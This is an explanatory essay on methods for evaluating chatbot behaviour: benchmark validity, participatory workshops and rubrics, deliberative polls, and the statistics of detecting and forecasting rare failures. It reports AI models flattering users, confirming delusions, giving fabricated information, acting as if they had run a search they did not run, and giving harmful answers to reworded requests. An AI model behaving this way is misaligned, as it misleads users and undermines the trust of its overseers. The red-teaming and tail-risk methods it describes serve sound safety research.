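Some qualitative researchers object to AI-led interviewing in principle. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, argue that Anthropic has collected qualitative data without doing qualitative inquiry. In their view, an AI interviewer follows instructions and cannot respond to tone, demeanor or the unspoken relationship between two people. It has no life history and so lacks positionality, the standpoint that affects what a researcher asks and what a participant is comfortable sharing. It also cannot be reflexive, which means examining how its assumptions affected the interview and telling readers about them.

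The complaint about instructions seems overstated, because the interviewer does adapt its questions. Many people in the larger study began by talking about productivity, then turned to things like time with their families when asked what they hoped productivity would make possible. But this example also supports the point about reflexivity. A question about underlying hopes encourages people to look beyond work, so readers need to know why the interviewer asked it. Cotter and colleagues note that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions.

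The more important loss, compared with workshops, is discussion among participants. The eighty thousand interviews were separate, so they contain no exchange like the Pakistani participants' argument about traditional dress.

### Large numbers and bad measures

The main criticism of this view is that a large sample does not fix a bad measure. If a test of bias actually measures reading comprehension, running it a million times will still not measure bias, however precise the result is.

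Researchers can look for this problem by comparing measures. Two tests of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They set aside eight because of technical problems or because the models' scores were too close together. They then ranked the models on each of the other 48 and compared the rankings.

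For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two safety benchmarks with the same label was frequently close to zero or negative, so a model that ranked well on one might rank badly on the other. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, rankings on one reasoning test matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities.

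The scoring method also mattered, sometimes more than the concept. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks scored by a model judge from the rest, sharing that feature strongly predicted similar rankings, and sharing a concept no longer predicted them at all. This should also worry people who analyze usage logs, because a model does nearly all the scoring there.

Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, the model reads that John and Maria often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, this accuracy score is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial model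 releases.

"Bias" covers many things, and two safety benchmarks might each measure a different one well, so weak correlations between them do not prove that the benchmarks are badly built. The researchers make the same point. Still, a company that reports a good bias score implies that its system does well on bias in general, and these results give little reason to believe that.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences to examine how researchers build benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers defined the concept they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, with terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

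Only 16% of the benchmark papers in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Supporters of measurement at scale criticize workshops for lacking these. The review's figures are somewhat rough, because two experts reading the same paper had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52. But even if the 16% is off by a good deal, most benchmark papers also lack such estimates and tests.

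### How defenders reply

Defenders can answer that a benchmark may be useful even if its label is wrong. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. One general ability accounted for most of the variation between models, and the four work benchmarks did not form a group of their own, so by the usual structural test they measure nothing distinct. Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Predictions were better when based on several underlying abilities than on one, so the scores contained information that a single general ranking would lose.

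The improvement was modest, and it reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. Zhu was also predicting scores on other benchmarks, so the result does not show that any of these benchmarks predicts what happens in real use.

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may also come from models' unequal preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked models differently, but that the rankings became much more alike after every model received the same short adaptation to the task. If this holds more widely, benchmarks may agree better than raw scores suggest. The finding may not extend to safety, though, because people disagree about what safety means.

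The best reply is that measurement at scale exposed these faults. Desai and colleagues had scores from dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks, which allowed them to show that BBQ behaves like a reasoning test. A workshop report that consists of themes gives other researchers much less to check, so its faults may simply be harder to see. Weidinger and colleagues compare AI evaluation to the early history of the thermometer, when disagreements between instruments led scientists to build better ones and eventually to understand temperature better. They recommend revising benchmarks based on what happens after release, and combining several methods because no single instrument is perfect.

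This is a good argument for improving the measures, but unlike a temperature, Anthropic's 9% depends on a view of what is acceptable, in this case that good guidance includes frankness, pushback and praise in proportion to merit. A team that gave more weight to comforting people could grade the same 37,657 conversations and report a different rate without either team making an error.

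## The view that workshops should set the standard and other methods should measure against it

Counting how often an AI system agrees with its users cannot show how much agreement is too much. When Anthropic measured sycophancy in Claude, it chose its own standard. Supporters of this view would rather have the people affected by a system decide in workshops what counts as good or bad behavior. Benchmarks or log analysis would then measure how often that behavior occurs.

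This division of labor answers the common complaint that workshops use small samples. It matters much less that 24 people saw only 240 conversations if they are defining a fault rather than estimating its frequency. Written definitions should also make metrics easier to trust, because readers can see what a score is supposed to mean, which is unclear from many benchmark labels. The approach also saves effort, since people cannot meet to discuss every new version of a chatbot, but once they have agreed on criteria, a program can apply them to thousands of conversations.

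Supporters add that every evaluation already contains judgments about what is acceptable. When engineers build a classifier without first writing down a definition, those judgments are in the code and training labels, where few outsiders can find them. Anyone can read a written standard and object to it.

### From a concept to a count

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the framework behind much of this work. They adapted it from the social sciences, where researchers have measured disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for decades. The framework starts with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. Researchers systematize the concept by narrowing it to an explicit definition that connects the word to things they can observe. They then operationalize the definition by building instruments such as annotation guidelines, classifiers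 and scoring rules. Finally, they apply the instruments to data to get measurements. They should check that the result is valid at every stage, and may have to go back and revise.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. To systematize this concept, researchers might choose to consider women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They would then list the language patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease, and decide to add up how many times each one occurs.

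To turn the definition into a measurement, researchers have to decide who will do the counting. Linguists are good at identifying patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. Researchers also need a set of chatbot outputs to measure, and how they choose those outputs determines whether the result generalizes to the rest of the chatbot's behavior.

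Participants can contribute at any stage, but Wallach and colleagues see a particular opportunity at the first, because people can debate a definition without understanding how a classifier works. In the invented workshop, participants might decide that the chatbot may always acknowledge grief but should not endorse a user's unsupported belief about other people. Researchers could turn this into yes-or-no questions for a model judge and apply them to a random sample of conversations. The result would estimate how often the chatbot is "too quick to agree", as the participants define it, in a stated population. Somebody would still have to define "people in distress", which the participants may never have discussed.

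### Rubrics for six cultural artifacts

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) applied the whole sequence to image generators. The study's 27 participants came from three communities: ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighboring Kerala. Researchers from these communities chose two objects for each community. The UK participants discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil Nadu groups discussed a board game called pallanguzhi and a drum called the mridangam. The Kerala groups discussed the Kasavu saree, which is white with a gold border, and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat.

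In online sessions of about an hour, a facilitator presented images of an object, most of them AI-generated, and asked whether each could be shown to the public and why. Blind participants heard a prepared description of each image and could talk it over with a partner they had brought, who was usually sighted. Participants then listed the features that mattered most. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five and could argue with each other. Each British participant attended with only a partner, so the researchers had to find disagreements by comparing sessions.

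Participants cared most about whether the object would work and whether people could mistake it for something else. For example, a cane with a curved handle looked to them like a walking stick, which they associated mainly with sighted people. The researchers turned such comments into rubrics, one for each object, with 48 yes-or-no criteria in all. The cane rubric has seven criteria, including a long straight shape, some white on the body and no candy-cane stripes. An image passes only if it meets every criterion for its object.

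For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which a blind person cannot use. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. But its saree rubric overlapped heavily with the participants' version, so how much a workshop adds seems to depend on how well the model can already describe the object.

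Participants disagreed with each other about 33% of the workshop images, with rates ranging from 13% for the boat to 63% for the board game. The researchers dropped highly contested criteria, along with features that participants consistently considered less essential. A team member then applied the finished rubrics to the workshop images by hand, and the results matched the participants' majority judgment on over 80% of them.

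The 80% figure is partly circular, as Johnson and colleagues admit, because they had used the same judgments to write the rubrics. They say a better test would use new images and new judgments from participants. The figure suggests that the rubrics are a fair summary of the discussions, but it does not show how well they predict participants' judgments of new images.

The researchers then generated 300 new images, 50 of each object, with five image models. For each object, the team member who had run the workshops labeled the images by hand. By these labels, 40% of the canes passed, compared with 18% of the board games, 12% of the sarees, 10% of the drums, 8% of the notetakers and none of the boats.

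The rubrics also showed what each model got wrong. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five, drew nine acceptable canes out of ten, and its drums failed mainly because it added decoration. None of the other models' drums had a correct black membrane. Participants had never seen images from GPT Image-1, yet their criteria identified a specific fault that its developer could fix. This is the study's best evidence that a workshop's standard can be useful beyond the workshop.

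### What the model judge measured

The researchers then gave the rubrics to GPT-4o and asked it to judge the same 300 images. It agreed with the human labels on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. But most of the images were failures, so a rule that rejected every image would also have scored well. That rule would have agreed with the human labels on 92% of the notetaker images, against 82% for GPT-4o, and would also have beaten GPT-4o on the drum, the board game and the boat. The two would have tied on the saree. GPT-4o did clearly better only on the cane, with 84% agreement against 60%.

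Such a rule would be useless because it would never pass a good image. But the judge also did poorly on good images, passing only 22% of the board-game images that the human had passed.

The boat example shows how a standard can change when a judge applies it. The human passed none of the 50 images and the judge passed 17%, so a company that relied on the judge would have reported that about one boat in six was appropriate. The rubric requires the stern to be a straight, pointed tip angled slightly upward, and participants had called the stern's shape central to how the boat performs in a race. The human found a correct stern in one image (2%), while the judge found one in 59%. The judge was generally reliable on color and unreliable on shape and arrangement. It agreed with the human only 39% of the time on whether an image showed valid braille.

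The human's 0% is also questionable. In the workshop, a majority of participants accepted four of the 16 boats, but the rubric passed only one. The rubric was stricter than the participants for five of the six objects. One likely reason is that the rubric fails an image for a single fault, whereas the researchers counted an Indian participant's rating of "needs improvement" as acceptance. The Kerala participants might therefore have accepted some of the 50 new boats. Nobody asked them, so it is unclear whether 0% or 17% is closer to the share they would have accepted.

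The written criteria also left out some of what the participants meant. The researcher who had run the workshops and a colleague who had not worked with the participants both applied the rubrics, and they agreed on only 64% of the canes. They agreed much more often on the other objects, though most of those images were also failures. One saree criterion forbids "heavy embellishments". The researcher remembered that participants liked a decorated border and objected only to extra decoration on the body, but the colleague, who like the judge had only the text, took it to forbid all decoration.

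Errors at each step can also accumulate. Suppose a rubric matches the participants on 83% of images, a judge matches the rubric on 83%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The judge would then match the participants on only about 72%.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Johnson and colleagues did not try to get the best performance out of it. Newer models may be much better at seeing the shape of a stern. But no model can work out which decorations a group in Kerala considered heavy unless someone writes it down or supplies examples, and only a comparison with new human judgments would show whether the description or examples had worked.

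### Revising a definition of erasure

A workshop can start from an existing expert definition. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) began with one for erasure, which experts had defined as speech that disempowers a social group by playing down real differences, for example by denying that the group has suffered or by treating two groups as the same. The experts had listed 12 patterns of such speech. In six workshops in New York, 23 people gave their own examples and definitions and labeled sample sentences before seeing the experts' version.

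Participants agreed with most of the definition of erasure but were more careful about exclusion. They thought that limiting an event to women was exclusionary but not erasure. A version that told trans women to make their own spaces instead of "invading ours" did count as erasure, because it implied that trans women are not women. Participants also said the definition omitted the failure to credit a group for what it created. One cited the sale of mahjong to white audiences as if it were an original creation. The researchers proposed adding this failure to the definition.

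Nguyen and colleagues were less ready to adopt some participants' suggestion that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by giving others an excuse not to listen to them. They left this as an open question, noting that the labels describe political positions and not marginalized groups. That distinction is reasonable, but the researchers had the final say, and they state that they did not give participants full authority over the definition. They also report that their participants leaned liberal, so a more conservative group might have objected more strongly to the labels. Participants tended to say that the experts' definition looked reasonable once they had seen it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than their objections.

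The group discussed a system that wrote only about heterosexual couples when asked for love stories. One participant said it would be erasure if the system made the same assumption "even after prompting 100 times". No single story would be objectionable, so a judge that scored stories one at a time could pass all 100 and miss the problem. For behavior like this, a workshop's standard has to include how many outputs to compare and what pattern across them is unacceptable. The researchers did not build an instrument, so it is unknown whether the revised definition would produce better measurements.

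### From workshop findings to repeated tests

Software developers rerun regression tests after every change to check that old faults have not returned. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes doing the same with participants' concerns. Each concern would have its own identifier, a link to any change the developer made in response and a test that the developer could repeat on later releases. Mushkani examined four participatory AI projects in urban planning and found that they had recorded participation mainly as narrative, so an outsider could seldom trace a contribution to a specific change.

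For example, OpenAI could keep the prompt from the two-day workshop in which ChatGPT mistook an international student for an immigrant, write variations with other kinds of students and visas, and run them all on every new model. The variations matter because a developer could easily fix one prompt without fixing the underlying fault. Mushkani would also let community representatives pause a capability within organizations that adopt the scheme. So far the scheme is a design with a data format and has not been tried on a live system.

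Different users may also need different tests. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) observed 23 journalism practitioners at a day-long workshop on evaluating AI for newsrooms. Small groups discussed uses such as summarization and fact-checking, and values such as accuracy and transparency. The researchers found tensions between stakeholders' needs. They used the workshop to design an evaluation "cookbook" that journalists can experiment with, and built a prototype for one task, extracting information. This approach seems sensible if even people in the same profession want different things from a test, though it makes results harder to compare.

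Once researchers have criteria, they can clearly count how often models meet them at scale. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. According to a model judge, the models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. A majority of expert reviewers agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they checked.

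This benchmark's criteria came from experts and earlier benchmarks, though the platform also invites affected communities to contribute. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins, and they acknowledge that one group may disagree with another's answer.

### Public forums and deliberative polls

A company could instead take its standard from a much larger group. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend deliberative poll by video on how chatbots should behave. It covered 38 proposals and had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, plus a control group of another 1,108 people who took only the surveys. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the event and its results.

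Some results would make usable standards. Opposition to making chatbots as humanlike as possible, even without informing the user, rose from 61% to 71% among American participants, from 54% to 64% among Brazilians, and by smaller amounts in Germany and Spain. Opinion was much less settled on how a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot. The share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, and no option won a majority in any country. A benchmark that penalized a chatbot for leaving out the reminder would therefore have had little public support.

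Even clear majorities can be hard to turn into a test. After the forum, 78% of Brazilian participants wanted developers to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship and avoid romance. But 64% also agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law, so at least 42% supported both. Perhaps they thought that users may ask for romance and chatbots should decline, but the percentages do not show this, so anyone writing a rubric would have to guess.

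The organizers say the results generalize to the populations of the four countries. They weighted the answers to match each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. But only 9.4% of the people in the initial survey took part, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting cannot correct.

*DeliberationBench* uses the opinion changes in such events as a standard for how chatbots should influence people. Its researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including the US part of Meta's forum. They ran a randomized experiment in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. On average, the models tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The control group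 showed no such association.

One notable difference was that the original polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points, while the conversations with models left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

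The method is attractive because people only have to accept that deliberation is a good way to change one's mind, without deciding which political opinion is correct. But experts still select the briefing materials, the data are entirely American, and polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A model could also match the direction of a poll while using worse arguments, or depart from it because it gave people better information. The researchers therefore advise investigating large differences case by case and warn against training models to match the polls.

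### Whose standard it is

Whether a small group has the authority to set a standard for everyone else depends partly on whether the standard is a matter of fact. Ten blind people can establish that braille cells have two columns of dots as well as a thousand could, because they only need to be right, and a reference book can confirm that they are.

Blind participants in the British sessions consistently preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, although many real devices have ordinary ones. Johnson and colleagues use this as an example of a community choosing how others should see it. But their rubric accepts either keyboard, so the preference did not affect the scores. Accepting both may have been right, since ten people cannot speak for all blind people in Britain. The researchers say that their small convenience sample does not support claims about whole communities, and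 that a cane rubric from Tanzania might look different.

People from Kerala have a better claim than anyone else to say how a Kerala boat should look. It is much less clear who should decide how a chatbot talks to people in distress. Those users have a stake, but so do their families, and clinicians may know more about which replies do harm. A workshop could include people from all three groups and still have no mandate from the millions of other people who use the chatbot.

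Large forums have a stronger claim to represent the public, but they produce general principles, while small workshops can produce criteria precise enough to score. A workshop could draft the criteria and a representative sample could then vote on them, with the disputed examples attached, but none of these studies tried this. It is also unclear how far the facilitator and the other participants shaped what a group agreed on, which matters more if the group's conclusion becomes a rule for everybody.

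### What happens to disagreement

A rubric of yes-or-no criteria cannot record an unresolved argument. Some of the British participants objected to pictures of canes with red reflective tape, and others found them acceptable. The researchers learned that red tape often indicates that the user is deafblind, so the detail can matter a good deal, but they left it out of the rubric because it was contested. An image with red tape now passes if it meets the other criteria, which in practice decides the dispute in favor of the participants who accepted the tape.

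Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested criteria can reproduce dominant views. Majority votes carry the same risk. Participants disagreed on 63% of the board-game images, but the researchers gave each image a single label and counted ties as inappropriate. A person who saw only the labels would not know that most were disputed. A majority vote would also remove the Pakistani participants' argument about traditional dress from the data.

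Researchers could avoid this by keeping the contested criteria and reporting results both with and without them. For a chatbot, they could write one rubric based on the views of participants who want it to challenge a distressed user's beliefs and another based on the views of those who think it should offer comfort first. If a new version does worse than the old one on both rubrics, the company can reject it without settling the disagreement. If it does worse on one and better on the other, the company has to take a side, and it can tell users which one it took.

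## How much a small number of people and conversations can show

Once people agree on what counts as a fault, they will want to know how often it occurs. How much they can learn about that from a workshop depends partly on the number of conversations. The 240 conversations in the invented workshop are plenty to find a common fault but far too few to find a rare one.

### The chance of seeing a behavior at all

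Suppose a chatbot shows some behavior in a proportion p of its conversations. A randomly chosen conversation then has a 1 − p chance of not containing it. If n such conversations are independent, the chance that none of them contains the behavior is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a workshop's 240 conversations is about 21% (1 − 0.999^240). The organizers would need about 3,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

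| How often the behavior occurs | Chance of at least one case in 240 conversations | Expected cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 1,000 |

If organizers never see the behavior, they can use the same formula to put an upper bound on its rate. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of n conversations without the behavior. The answer is very close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. For 240 conversations, the upper bound is about 3/240, or 1.25%.

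Drug-safety researchers use this rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 240 conversations involved a user in distress, the upper bound for those conversations would be 7.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. That matters here too, because a participant who doesn't recognize bad medical advice will record the conversation as problem-free.

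If the behavior turns up once, we know it occurs, but its frequency is still very uncertain. One case in 240 is a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 2.3%.

### Rare events in a very large service

A workshop that finds no cases of a behavior cannot rule out that it could occur in up to 1.25% of conversations. If a chatbot has a billion users who each have one conversation a day, a behavior at that rate would occur 12.5 million times a day.

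*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of disempowerment in conversations from December 2025, found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude did things like confirm a delusional belief or give the user fabricated information. At that rate, the invented workshop would have about a 17% chance of seeing at least one case. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases daily. With a billion, it would have 760,000.

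This rate measures potential harm, since the researchers usually could not see what users went on to believe or do. It also depends on the classifier, a Claude model. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. False alarms also matter more when events are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases.

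A workshop is more likely to find examples of a behavior if it reviews conversations on subjects where that behavior is more common. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. At 8%, 240 ordinary conversations about relationships and lifestyle should include about 19 cases. The organizers could then study the behavior closely, as long as they did not present the result as the rate across all of the chatbot's conversations.

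A small group may also lack the users who matter most. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an estimated 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If organizers picked 24 weekly users at random, they would have a 3.5% chance of including at least one such user.

### Why 24 people may count as 12

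All these calculations assume that observations are independent, but those from people at the same table are not. Participants hear the same facilitator, see each other's examples and tend to move toward each other's opinions as they talk. If one points out that the chatbot flatters people, the others will probably start noticing it too. Six complaints from that table then carry less information than six from people who have never met.

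The correlation within groups, r, measures how similar answers are among people at the same table. It is 0 if people at the same table answer no more alike than people at different tables, and 1 if everyone at a table gives the same answer. When r is above 0, errors cancel out less in the overall average, and its variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people per table. The effective sample size is therefore n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of participants.

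For 24 people at tables of six with r = 0.2, this gives 24 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 12. If 16 of the 24 said the chatbot was too agreeable, the margin of error on that 67% would be about 27 percentage points, compared with about 19 for 24 independent people. The 0.2 is an assumption, and four tables are too few to estimate it well. With r = 0.05 the group would be equivalent to about 19 independent people, and with r = 1 it would be equivalent to four, one for each table.

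Repeated conversations by one person raise the same problem, because people return to the same subjects and write in the same style. With ten conversations per person and r = 0.2, the 240 conversations count as about 86 independent ones, and the upper bound after zero cases rises from 1.25% to about 3.5%. If the behavior depended entirely on who was typing, they would count as only 24, and the bound would be about 12%. Correlation within tables would raise these bounds further, unless it was already at its maximum.

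Wording can greatly change what a model does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one of its rewordings. Someone who always phrases things the same way might have ten conversations without using a wording that is likely to produce a harmful answer.

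Participants also usually see just one reply to each message. When Angell and colleagues took the single most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 replies per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, so these figures do not carry over to the leading chatbots. But a participant who asks once and gets a good answer has learned little about the worst answers the same question can produce.

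### Provocative prompts

Participants can find more faults by trying to cause them, as people did in the second session of the two-day ChatGPT workshop. But then the share of conversations that go wrong depends on how hard they try.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 30% of a workshop's provocative conversations. If conversations like these make up a tenth of real use, they add 3 percentage points to the chatbot's overall failure rate. If they make up one conversation in 10,000, they add 0.003 points. The workshop measures how often the chatbot fails in these conversations, but not how common they are in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to automated red teaming, which finds extreme failures but doesn't show how likely an independently chosen prompt is to cause one.

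Large tests can also be unrepresentative of ordinary use. OpenAI scored one version of GPT-5 at 27% and the next at 92% on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. It had selected the conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

Difficult prompts can also be little better than chance at showing whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of bad replies with those in real use after the release. Where the rate of a behavior changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted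 the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time on the same kinds of behavior.

Estimates of particular rates from the random sample could also be badly wrong. In one fault, the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common in real use as Williams and colleagues had predicted. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

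Researchers can estimate how often a model gives harmful replies from a sample that deliberately contains too many of them, if they know how much more likely they made each reply. Angell and colleagues altered models to make harmful replies more likely, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates roughly matched those from brute-force sampling, with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. Workshop results can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows how much more likely a participant is than an ordinary user to type a given message.

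Organizers could avoid the problem by having participants judge replies to a random sample of real messages instead of writing their own. They could start with the public WildChat collection, though its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The rates Williams and colleagues predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those predicted from recent private data. Participants would lose the chance to explore, so it might be best to use both methods and report the results separately.

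### Saturation and the five-user rule

Qualitative researchers can justify small samples because they are usually trying to learn what people think rather than how many people think it. They often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews or groups yield few new themes. In *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017) tested how soon that happens by analyzing 40 focus groups in which African American men in Durham, North Carolina, talked about seeking health care. Two or three groups were enough to identify more than 80% of all the themes, and three to six were enough for 90%. Three groups were also enough to identify all of the most common themes.

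Studies of individual interviews give similar results. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, researchers who interview people with fairly similar backgrounds approach saturation after about 12 to 20 interviews, and a more recent systematic review found much the same. More varied groups require more interviews. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites work across several sites and cultures that needed 20 to 40 interviews to reach saturation on the themes common to all of them.

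Not all qualitative researchers accept these numbers. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject attempts to specify how many interviews or groups are enough for a thematic analysis. The numbers also depend partly on how finely researchers divide a transcript into themes, because those who use a few broad themes will run out of new ones sooner.

Reaching saturation involves much the same arithmetic as finding a rare behavior. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) used simulations to show that the number of sources a researcher needs depends more on how likely each source is to mention an idea than on how many ideas there are. Three focus groups can be enough because many people in a community share the same main concerns, so each group is likely to mention them.

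If the participants in the invented workshop were fairly similar, those at its four tables probably voiced most of the main opinions that such people hold about the chatbot. But those are opinions, and a participant may be basing them on ten conversations from that morning, whereas the men in Durham were drawing on years of experience with doctors and hospitals. Even if the fourth table raised no new concerns, there would still be a 79% chance that a once-in-1,000 behavior had not appeared at any table.

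Software designers have a similar rule, that five users are enough to find about 85% of the problems in a design. It goes back to *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted a statistical model to 11 studies. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) made the rule popular. It gives the number of problems that n users find as N(1 − (1 − L)^n), where N is the total number of problems and L is the proportion that a single user finds. Nielsen put the typical value of L at 31%, so five users would find 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, of the problems.

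This is the earlier formula with 31% in place of one in 1,000. Five users are enough only because the typical problem affects nearly a third of users. If each user found 5% of the problems, five users would find about 23%.

The average value of L can also hide large differences between problems. If half the problems in a design each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%, L is still 31%, but five users would find about 99% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 54% overall. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* argues that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about individual differences in problem discovery and that its advocates chose an optimistic L. In the data the paper reexamines, the formula worked for simple counts of problems but could be highly misleading when frequency and severity were considered.

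*Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a direct test in which 60 people used the same system and the researcher repeatedly drew random sets of five from them. The average set found about 85% of the problems, as the rule predicts, but some sets found 99% and others only 55%. A team that tests five users once cannot know which kind of set it has. With 20 users, even the worst set found 95%.

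The rule is harder still to apply to a chatbot. Everyone who tries to pay on a shopping site sees the same checkout page, so each of them could be confused by the same button. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and nobody can list all the problems those replies might contain, so nobody can tell whether a study has found 85% of them. The rule may still work for faults that appear in most conversations, such as long-winded answers.

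### Forecasting rare behaviors from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate the risk of failures that a test is too small to catch. A message that gets a safe reply may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one, which they call the message's elicitation probability. If researchers can measure it, they learn how close each message came to causing a failure, even when none occurred.

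The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability p of every message in the test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect these points to lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fit a line and extend it to the scale they care about. For example, a test of 1,000 messages might show how the score rises from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the line would then predict the score of the riskiest message in 100,000.

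Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 messages to predict the highest probability that any one message among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit a harmful output. The messages asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer requires sampling many replies to each message.

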